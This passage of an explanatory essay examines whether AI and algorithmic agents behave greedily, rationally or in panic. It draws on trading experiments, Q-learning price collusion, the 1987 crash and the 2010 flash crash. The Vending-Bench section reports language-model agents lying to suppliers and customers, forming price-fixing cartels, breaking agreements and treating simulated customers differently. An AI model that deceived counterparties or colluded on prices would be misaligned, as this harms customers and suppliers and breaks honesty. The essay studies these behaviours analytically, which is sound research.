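The same mistake matters more when news is rare. The price then moves slowly and lags behind what an informed trader can learn from the trading history, so following the crowd is sometimes the most profitable choice whatever the signal. In one round, the price was about 62 after four purchases and one sale. The asset's expected value was 96 after a white signal and 83 after a blue one, so a trader should have bought in either case. Claude 3.7 valued it at 70 after white and 30 after blue, and chose to sell on blue.

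Hansen and Lee's table counts that losing choice as rational. Herding was the best option in about 37% of the models' decisions in this version, but the models never herded. They therefore made the best choice between 61% and 63% of the time, well short of 97%. The professionals made it at most 55% of the time, including the 4% of decisions in which Hansen and Lee estimate that they herded profitably. The models still made the best choice more often than the professionals.

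Hansen and Lee, who presented a revised version of the study in June 2026, also tried to steer the models towards maximum profit by stating in the prompt, round by round, when herding was the best choice. The average expected profit when news was rare rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the game's currency. But the models herded profitably in only 47% of decisions, while herding was the best choice in 82%. Nova Pro never herded profitably. It isn't clear that more computing power would have helped, since the prompt already contained the answer.

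Telling the models to act as homo economicus and use all available information had little effect. When every trader had a signal, the models made the rational choice 59% of the time with this instruction and 61% without it. The figure was 90% when the prompt told them to act like a typical human partly driven by greed and fear, but their explanations did not refer to either role, so the difference may mean little. Changing the value of the game's currency from nothing to £1 million a unit made almost no difference.

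The colour of the signals affected the models' choices, though it should not have mattered. When news was rare, the models made the rational choice 99% of the time if green meant good news and red meant bad. With the colours swapped, the figure fell to 51%, and Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, handled both colour schemes.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models can do far harder mathematics than the short calculation these four skipped, so they will probably make fewer such mistakes. But skill at mathematics does not guarantee that an agent will notice when a decision calls for a calculation.

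### A missed dominant strategy

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do, so an agent that finds one doesn't need to predict their choices. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*) tested whether language models could find one in a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins.

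When only two people play, the lower number always wins, because the target, two thirds of the average, is always below the midpoint between the two numbers. If one person picks 20 and the other 60, the average is 40 and the target is about 27, which is closer to 20. Picking zero therefore never loses, but none of the models played this dominant strategy.

Most people fail the guessing game too. Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The Two-Person Beauty Contest*, found that only about 10% of students and 37% of researchers tested at academic conferences chose zero. The guessing-game study of language models is therefore good evidence that they are not perfect maximisers, but it is only weak evidence that they do worse than people.

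In larger groups, most of the models picked lower numbers than people do and adjusted their choices to the opponents described in the prompt. Lower numbers are closer to the equilibrium, in which everyone picks zero, but they don't always win. If a group's average is 36, the target is 24, and a player who picks zero because they expect perfectly rational opponents loses to anyone who guesses 24.

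Language models have done better than people in tests of consistency, the main requirement of the economist's model. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked a GPT model to divide budgets between options as prices changed. Its choices were more consistent than those of people given the same tasks, but its consistency depended on how the researchers worded the questions. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into experimental asset markets. The models tended to price the asset near its true value, whereas people in such markets often produce bubbles.

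### Zero-intelligence traders

A market that works well does not prove that the programs trading in it are rational. Gode and Sunder tested this inference in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) by replacing the people in a double auction with programs that generated prices at random. These "zero-intelligence" traders did not seek profit, remember anything or learn. One group followed a single rule, never to trade at a loss, so a buyer that valued an item at $2.00 could bid any amount from zero to $2.00.

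Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest possible total. Across five markets, the random traders who obeyed the rule averaged about 99%, and human traders averaged about 98%. Random traders without the rule averaged about 78%, because they often paid more for an item than it was worth to them.

A small example shows why one rule is so effective. Five buyers have limits of $0.50, $1.00, $1.50, $2.00 and $2.50, and five sellers have the same limits. The largest possible total gain is $3.00, which the group reaches if the $2.00 and $2.50 buyers trade with the $0.50 and $1.00 sellers. Now suppose the $1.00 buyer, who ideally would buy nothing, trades with the $0.50 seller. That trade adds $0.50, and the remaining traders can gain up to $2.00 more, so the total can still reach $2.50, or 83% of the maximum. Such mistakes are also limited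 because buyers with high limits make higher random bids on average, and so tend to trade first.

Prices in these markets also moved towards the equilibrium, much as they do with human traders. Cliff showed in 1997 that this depended on the conditions Gode and Sunder had chosen. The shapes of their supply and demand curves meant that the average random price was bound to fall near the equilibrium, but with other ordinary shapes it settled elsewhere. He designed ZIP to find out how little intelligence a trader needed to avoid this failure, not to beat people, though it later did so in the IBM auctions.

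An efficient market is therefore poor evidence that its traders are rational. Foresight notes that individual profits do distinguish people from random traders, because they show how far each trader's earnings differ from what they would have earned at the equilibrium price. The IBM experiments avoid the problem because they compared the profits of people and programs in the same market.

Even individual profits may reveal little about how sophisticated a trader is. *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wright and Wellman, 2018) compared zero-intelligence traders with learning agents that could respond to the state of the market. The learning agents earned more, but well-tuned zero-intelligence traders earned nearly as much.

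Better individual choices can also make a market less accurate. Hansen and Lee simulated their rare-news market over 100 rounds. When every trader followed their own signal, even when another choice would have been more profitable, prices converged on the true value. When every trader maximised expected profit, the average error never fell to zero, because a few misleading early signals could lead traders to herd in the wrong direction.

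A trading contest at the Santa Fe Institute with a $10,000 prize produced another example. Todd Kaplan's entry won, beating programs that used statistical forecasting and machine learning. It waits until the best bid and the best offer are close together, a bargain appears or the market is about to close, and then takes the available deal if the profit is large enough. This works only while other traders find a sensible price. If every trader runs Kaplan's program, nobody trades until just before the close, and those late prices do not settle at the equilibrium.

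## Would a programmed agent be greedy?

Greed, in the sense of always seeking more, can be written in one line of code. The program that maximised expected profit in the IBM auctions would have taken another cent however much it had already earned, because its objective rose with every cent.

A designer can also write an objective that does level off. Suppose a program has to raise $10,000 to repair a roof, and its utility for a sum of *x* dollars is

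$$U(x) = \min(x,\ 10{,}000)$$

The roof program can take a certain $10,000 or toss a coin for $30,000 or nothing. A profit maximiser would toss the coin, which is worth $15,000 on average. The roof program has no use for money beyond $10,000, so it values the toss at 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 and takes the certain sum.

The program's behavior also depends on how its objective scores results below the target. If it scores 1 for reaching $10,000 and 0 for anything less, a program holding $6,000 on the last day will trade all of it for a 5% chance of $10,000. Its owner would consider this reckless gambling, although money above $10,000 adds nothing to the program's score.

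Greed in the sense of overreaching is harder to identify, because a correct calculation can look like it. A program might start with $100 and be allowed to bet any part of its money, ten times in a row, on a coin that wins 60% of the time and pays even odds. Betting everything each time maximises the expected final amount, which is 100 × 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about $619. But this strategy has a 0.6% chance of producing $102,400 and a 99.4% chance of leaving the program with nothing. The program has pursued its objective correctly, though its owner may well have wanted a different one. Programs can also overreach by mistake, and language models playing a simulated slot machine have kept betting until they went bankrupt.

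### Resources as a means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an agent has a reason to acquire resources even if its goal has nothing to do with wealth, because money, energy and computing power help with almost any goal. His chess program values only winning games, but it could win more on a faster computer, and money buys faster computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. An objective that levels off does not entirely prevent it. If there is a 1% chance that thieves will take the roof money before the builders arrive, the program raising that money has a reason to raise a second $10,000 as a reserve.

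Learning agents at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, behaved similarly in a very simple game. Coyle (2017), in *Homo Economicus, AIs, humans and rats*, describes how agents built to decide like homo economicus gathered apples peacefully while there were plenty, but attacked each other with lasers when apples became scarce. The more intelligent agents (those with larger neural networks) were more aggressive. A hit earned no points, but it removed the rival for a while and left more apples for the shooter. Coyle comments that self-interested maximisation is computationally easy and cooperation is complex. However, in DeepMind's second game, which rewarded two wolves for catching their prey together, the agents with larger networks cooperated more. In both games, the more capable agents were better at whatever the rewards favoured.

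The main objection to Omohundro is that a resource can be useful but not worth the time or risk of getting it. Acquiring a faster computer takes time, and seizing one gives people a reason to switch the chess program off. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. Omohundro's defenders can reply that money is one of the best ways to keep options open. That seems right to a point, but it assumes an agent that plans far ahead and can act on many parts of the world, so it doesn't apply to a program that can only choose between fifteen prices.

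### Pricing algorithms

Such a program can still try to charge more, and competition is supposed to stop it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether learning agents would learn on their own to avoid competing. Pricing software was already common by then. The paper cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015.

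Their agents used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. The cell *Q*(*s*, *a*) holds an estimate of all the profit that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*, with later profits counting for a little less. In the experiment, the situation was the pair of prices that two firms had charged in the previous period, and the action was one of 15 prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each period the agent updates the cell it has just used:

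$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the profit the agent has just earned, *s'* is the new situation, α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the future. If α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the cell holds 100, the firm earns 6 and the best cell in the next row also holds 100, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 95) = 100.15. The agent usually picks the price with the highest estimate, which computer scientists call the "greedy" action without meaning anything moral by it. Sometimes it picks a price at random to learn more, but it does this less often over time.

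In the main version of the market, each firm's product costs $1 to make. The study's demand formula implies the following profits, scaled so that a firm earns 100 when both firms charge the competitive price.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | 100 | 100 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, $1.92 | 151 | 151 |
| A cuts to $1.66 while B stays at $1.92 | 185 | 90 |

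Either firm can gain by undercutting, but if both keep doing it they end up at $1.47. High prices last only if a firm that undercuts loses more later than it gains now. Suppose B responds to A's cut and both firms charge $1.47 for one period. A gains 34 from the cut but loses 51 in that period, so the cut leaves it worse off.

The agents learned strategies of this kind. Their profits reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. In the main experiment they reached 85%, or about 144 in the units of the table. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to the old level. Nobody had told the agents to collude. They could not communicate, and they started with no knowledge of the market. Such collusion would be hard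 to address under antitrust law, which typically targets explicit agreements.

High prices alone would not have proved collusion, because a program that has failed to learn can also charge too much. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak found that short-sighted Q-learning agents with no memory held back output even more than far-sighted ones, although agents without memory can't punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether their own agents were making mistakes, and found that on the whole they charged high prices because doing so was profitable. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, each agent's pricing was the best possible response to the other's, and on average an agent gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit. The researchers also lowered δ, which made the agents care less about the future and so less about later punishment. With δ at 0.35,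 the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%, and rounding in the list of allowed prices could account for most of what remained. The profit gain rose slightly again at even lower values of δ, which the researchers attributed to worse learning.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. Where two stations competed, their margins over wholesale cost did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn not to undercut each other. Margins did not rise at stations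 without a local competitor, so the increase probably did not come just from judging demand better. The researchers could not inspect the programs, so they could not rule out that somebody had written the pricing rules by hand.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed language-model agents in a simulated market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw past prices and profits, kept notes and was instructed to pursue long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, again with no instruction to collude. They charged less when the prompt included a reminder that a lower price usually increases sales. The agents that charged more also expressed more concern in their written reasoning about starting a price war.

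### How robust is the collusion?

Q-learning is extremely slow. At a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' agents needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. That would take 19 months for a firm that changed its price every minute, and over 2,300 years for one that changed it daily. The researchers reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that they deliberately chose a method that learns slowly without supervision. The language-model experiments are a better reply, because those agents needed only a few hundred periods.

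More seriously, the collusion can be fragile. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested agents that had learned to collude in training under new conditions. The collusion consistently broke down and prices became competitive, because the agents had fitted their behaviour too closely to the rivals they had trained with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices ended up close to the competitive level when agents also learned from estimates of what they would have earned at prices they didn't charge. The literature review in *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of collusion between Q-learning agents depends on timing and on what the agents can observe. It also cites work in which firms run by language models with memory divided up markets by specialising in different goods,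 without communicating directly.

This fragility matters a good deal for consumers, but it has little to do with greed, since an agent that charges $1.47 because its rival keeps undercutting it has the same objective as one that charges $1.90.

### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tells language-model agents to make money in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the simulation mainly to test whether models could keep a simple business running over a long period, but also whether they could acquire capital. In the current version, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and deal with refund requests. In the prompt it published in February 2026 with its results for Claude Opus 4.6, Andon Labs told the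 agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances as of September.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 |

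The order of the last three means little, since the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the figure for Opus 5 a margin of about $2,100 either way. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as the best model.

Some agents have deceived customers and suppliers while trying to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists false claims about paying refunds to customers among the habits of earlier Claude models. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate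 shipments.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Opus 4.8 joined a price-fixing agreement, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and threatened another agent with a price war for charging less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This gap is only suggestive, because two equally collusive models would differ by this much about one time in ten.

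The agents did not always keep their agreements. In a July test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, recounts that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 as soon as the others agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty. Over the whole test, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

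Rough arithmetic suggests why an agent might do this. Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day in total and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50 a day. An agent that drops to $2.14 sells all 90 and earns $57.60. If the others then match its price and go no lower, each earns $19.20 a day, so the agent that cut its price gains $38.10 on the first day and loses only 30 cents a day afterwards. Matching a one-cent cut therefore leaves undercutting profitable, whereas the Q-learning agents punished it severely enough to make it unprofitable.

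It isn't clear that the misconduct raised profits overall. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5, which had refused every cartel, and Opus 4.8. In September, both the winner and the losers used deception. Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs never caught deceiving anyone, earned much less than its more devious predecessor Opus 4.7, but it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". This was greed in the sense of an error, because a high margin is worth nothing without sales.

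### Greed or obedience?

A salesman whose boss tells him to do whatever it takes can say he was following orders. A language-model agent has a better claim to that excuse, because it had no stake in the vending machine before it was prompted and the money is not its own. On this view, any greed belongs to whoever wrote the instruction.

But obedience does not explain why models with the same task behaved so differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude, reasoning that "ethics and integrity matter more" than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 once refused for the worse reason that collusion was risky and probably against the rules. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The instruction provides the goal, and each model's training strongly influences which means it will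 use. Circumstances may matter too. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which agent-run businesses often went bankrupt, and found that the pressure to recover losses could lead agents to choose different tools, often harmful ones.

Andon Labs has also let models run real businesses, where they have not shown much greed. *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk (Petersson, 2026), describes a café in Stockholm where Google's Gemini model agreed to give a customer a 99% discount. The company's AI-run radio stations spent money almost as soon as they received it, partly on new songs. GPT-5.5, which took over the café, was much harder to persuade, but it also turned down an influencer who offered publicity in exchange for a free item, a trade that might have been profitable.

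These cases are a handful of anecdotes, but the simulations are also limited because the agents often identify them as simulations. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because the customer was simulated, which doesn't show how it would treat a real customer. Petersson and his colleagues now start a simulation from a copy of a real business at some point in its history, which he says makes models much less likely to identify it as a simulation.

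The more direct way to separate greed from obedience is to change the instruction. A greedy person still wants money after the boss asks for something else. If a model lies to suppliers when told to maximise its balance, but stops lying when told to earn $5,000 honestly and stops trading once it has the $5,000, then it was being obedient. The pricing experiments of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer are some evidence of obedience, since adding one reminder about sales lowered the agents' prices, though not all the way to the competitive level.

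## Would a programmed agent panic?

A program that turns down Bernoulli's lottery ticket on behalf of a poor owner is being cautious, as its owner would want. Panic would mean selling something for less than it is worth by the owner's standard.

No rush of alarm will make a program do that, but software has sold at absurdly low prices for reasons unrelated to emotion.

### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was a trading strategy of the 1980s that was supposed to limit an investor's losses if the stock market fell. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, explains that computer models calculated the best split between stocks and cash at each level of the market. When prices fell the models called for fewer stocks, and when prices rose they called for more. A simplified rule of this kind is

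$$\text{stocks} = 3 \times (\text{total wealth} - \text{floor})$$

where the floor is the sum the investor cannot afford to go below. A fund with $100 million and a floor of $80 million holds $60 million in stocks and the rest in cash. If stocks fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and has $94 million left. The rule now allows it 3 × 14 = $42 million in stocks, and it holds $54 million, so it sells $12 million. After another 10% fall it sells a further $8.4 million.

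An owner who has to keep $80 million for pensions may want the agent to sell after every fall, even though this looks like fear. The rule protects that $80 million unless stocks lose more than a third of their value between one trade and the next.

It also assumes that the fund can always sell near the latest price. That is reasonable for one fund selling $12 million. But if funds with $100 billion between them follow the same rule, a 10% fall makes them try to sell $12 billion, which pushes prices down further and triggers more sales. On 12 October 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

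Prices began to slide two days later, after news of a large US trade deficit and a proposed tax law that would have made company takeovers less attractive. By the end of the week, the insurers had sold less than their models required. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for President Reagan, found that the first declines set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and by a few mutual funds whose investors wanted their money back. On the Monday, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in futures, which are contracts tied to the later value of a stock index. Because the insurers' rules were predictable, other institutions guessed that they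 had more to sell and sold first. Prices fell as a result, which led the insurers to sell again.

It is still hard to say how much of the crash was due to portfolio insurance. Carlson also points to late information about trades and to demands that investors put up more cash to cover their losses. Some of the selling came from human nervousness. Shortly after one o'clock, news broke that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, might talk to the New York Stock Exchange about briefly halting trading. Traders reportedly sold more because they feared that a closure would leave them unable to get out of their positions. The programs probably made a serious fall worse, but they did not start it.

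The task force recommended circuit breakers, which are rules that limit price moves or stop trading when prices move too far. Exchanges later adopted rules for pausing trading temporarily, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. The crash gave mixed evidence for them. On the Tuesday, two Chicago exchanges suspended trading in index futures and options around midday and stocks began to recover, but stocks fell again when the futures market reopened. The day before, the rumour of a halt had also caused sales. A trigger that everyone knows in advance makes such rumours less likely, though traders may still hurry to sell as prices approach it.

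### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the events in a joint report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises.

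Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5%. Offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next. If the volume rose to 50,000, it would try to sell about 4,500, even if the extra trades came from people passing the same contracts back and forth.

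Something close to that happened. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while the mutual fund's program was still selling. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster.

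At 2:45:13 the high-frequency traders began rapidly buying and reselling among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came forward. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The program kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51, still without taking price into account. By 3:08 the E-Mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

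The regulators did not name the seller. MarketWatch reports that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The seller's program sold about 35,000 contracts up to 2:45, but others were selling too. By then, all the investors who were reducing their positions that day had together sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while those who were building up positions had bought only about 50,000.

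The high-frequency traders' part in the crash is easy to overstate. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. The second-by-second relationship between their holdings and prices was statistically much the same while prices were falling on 6 May as on the earlier days. It did change for slower traders who also acted as intermediaries between buyers and sellers.

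People who panic change their behavior, but the high-frequency programs apparently traded as usual, selling quickly when they held too much. On a calm day other traders buy what the programs sell, but on 6 May these sales added to the selling and raised the trading volume that set the mutual fund program's pace. The high-frequency traders therefore did not start the crash but probably deepened it. This comparison with normal trading is incomplete because Kirilenko and colleagues could see only completed trades, and would have missed a program that cancelled its offers to buy.

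Frightened people did cause some of the behaviour that afternoon. When prices plunged, many firms' programs for trading individual shares paused automatically so that staff could decide what to do. A number of firms told regulators that seeing so many prices fall together made them fear a cataclysmic event they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", placeholder bids that dealers post far from the market price because they have to quote something. Some shares changed hands for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

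The simplest remedy is to include price in the selling rule. The same mutual fund company had earlier sold a similar quantity using manual trades and programs that accounted for price, time and volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. On 6 May, selling that many took about 20 minutes. A minimum price would have delayed the selling, but the company would then have gone longer without the protection it wanted.

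Pauses helped when they stopped everyone at once. A five-second stop gave programs time to reset and buyers time to send orders, though it would hardly calm a frightened person. When firms paused separately, each protected itself but left fewer buyers for the rest. After the crash, the SEC introduced a trial rule that halted trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five minutes.

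### Learned avoidance

A learning agent can become timid even if nobody writes it a selling rule and its only goal is the highest average reward.

Suppose an agent chooses every day between two suppliers. One always yields a profit of $10. The other yields $30 or nothing with equal odds, which averages $15. The agent knows what the steady supplier yields, and it stays with the variable one as long as its average profit there is at least $10.

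If the first day with the variable supplier yields nothing, the average is $0 and the agent leaves for good. If the first day yields $30, three bad days in a row will bring the average down to $7.50 and the agent leaves then. Let *r* be the probability that it ever leaves. After a bad first day it has left already. After a good one, its total is $20 ahead of what the steady supplier would have paid, and it has to lose that lead and then fall $10 behind. Each $10 step down has probability *r*, so

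$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}r^3$$

The solution below 1 is about 0.618, so the agent abandons the better supplier about 62% of the time and gives up an average of $5 a day from then on. It has a false belief about the supplier and has stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it. It isn't risk averse, since its objective counts only the average. Early good luck does no lasting damage, because the agent keeps using the supplier and finds out that the early results were lucky.

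This is called the hot stove effect. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, traces the name to work by Denrell and March in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

The obvious remedy is more exploration. If the agent picks a supplier at random on one day in ten, it returns to the variable one about once every 20 days even after a bad start, and its estimate gradually recovers. Once it prefers the better supplier, it still picks the worse one at random about every 20 days. This costs an average of 25 cents a day, much less than the $5 a day it would lose by staying with the worse supplier.

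Designers usually reduce exploration over time to avoid this loss, but a bias remains. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) studied ε-greedy, a widely used method that picks the option with the best average so far, except in a small share ε of rounds, when it picks at random. In their example, lever A always pays 0 and lever B pays 1 or −1 with equal odds. The levers are equally good on average, so a risk-neutral agent should end up using each half the time. Haupt and Narayanan proved that if exploration shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that it never effectively stops, the probability of choosing A approaches 1.

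This happens because B's average changes more slowly when it is below zero, since the agent then pulls B less often. Suppose ε has fallen to 2%. The agent pulls B in 99% of rounds when B's average is above zero, but in only 1% when it is below. If ten pulls bring the average back to zero, that takes about ten rounds from above and about 1,000 from below. The agent therefore spends most of its time rating B as the worse lever, and the imbalance grows as ε shrinks.

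If the variable option is better, the method eventually learns this, but it can take a long time. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a variable option with a higher average than the safe one, and the agent still avoided it for a long stretch.

Haupt and Narayanan offer two corrections. One divides each reward by the square root of the probability that the agent would choose that option. A result that had only a 1% chance of being collected then counts ten times as much, so a deficit disappears about as quickly as a lead. They proved that this works for two options that both average zero, one of them with a fixed reward, given enough exploration. In simulations it failed with three options. Dividing by the probability itself, the standard way to remove bias from the estimate, overcorrected and made the agent seek risk.

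The other correction is optimism. It adds a bonus to each option's average:

$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

Here *t* is the number of rounds so far, *N* is the number of times the agent has tried the option, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. With ρ = 2, after 1,000 rounds an option tried five times gets a bonus of 2.35, and one tried 995 times gets 0.17. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, this difference is enough to make the agent try the neglected option again. The correction works for any number of options, as long as the bonus is large enough.

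Haupt and Narayanan worry most about lending. A lender never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so a few early defaults in a group with variable credit histories could lead a learning program to keep refusing people who are as likely to repay as anyone else. They did not test any lender's software, so this is a prediction from their mathematics.

### Runs on a fund

The agents with the levers and suppliers did not have to consider what others would do. In a run, investors withdraw their money partly because they expect others to do the same. They can start before seeing anyone else withdraw, whereas in the herding that Hansen and Lee tested, traders copy choices they have already seen.

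Anand and colleagues built a simulated fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 could choose between redeeming a share now for $1 and staying. To pay out $1 the fund had to sell $1.25 of assets, because it had to sell in a hurry, and those who stayed bore the loss. If *W* investors redeemed, each one who stayed received

$$\frac{50 - 1.25W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly $1 if 20 investors do, and about 79 cents if all 29 of the others do. An investor who expects everyone else to stay should stay, and one who expects everyone else to leave should leave. Both outcomes are equilibria for values of θ between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range leaving is always better, and above it staying is.

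Perfectly rational investors can cause a run on a sound fund. Removing fear does not prevent the run, because redeeming is the right choice for anyone who correctly expects the others to redeem.

The researchers replaced the investors with two kinds of agent. Some used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind the pricing experiments, over 500,000 rounds. Others used DeepSeek's R1 language model, which received a description of the payoffs and reasoned about them in writing. In this first version, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language-model investors agreed when θ was very low or very high but split in between, although they all had the same instructions. Some expected the others to stay, some assumed the worst, and some thought the others were equally likely to stay or redeem. Their arithmetic was sound, but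 they had no common reason to expect one thing rather than another.

The researchers then made the payoff risky without changing its average. The fund's investments now returned $2 per dollar with probability θ and nothing otherwise. An investor who cares only about the average should behave as before, and the language-model investors did. The Q-learning investors redeemed far more, even at values of θ where staying invested was the better choice whatever the others did.

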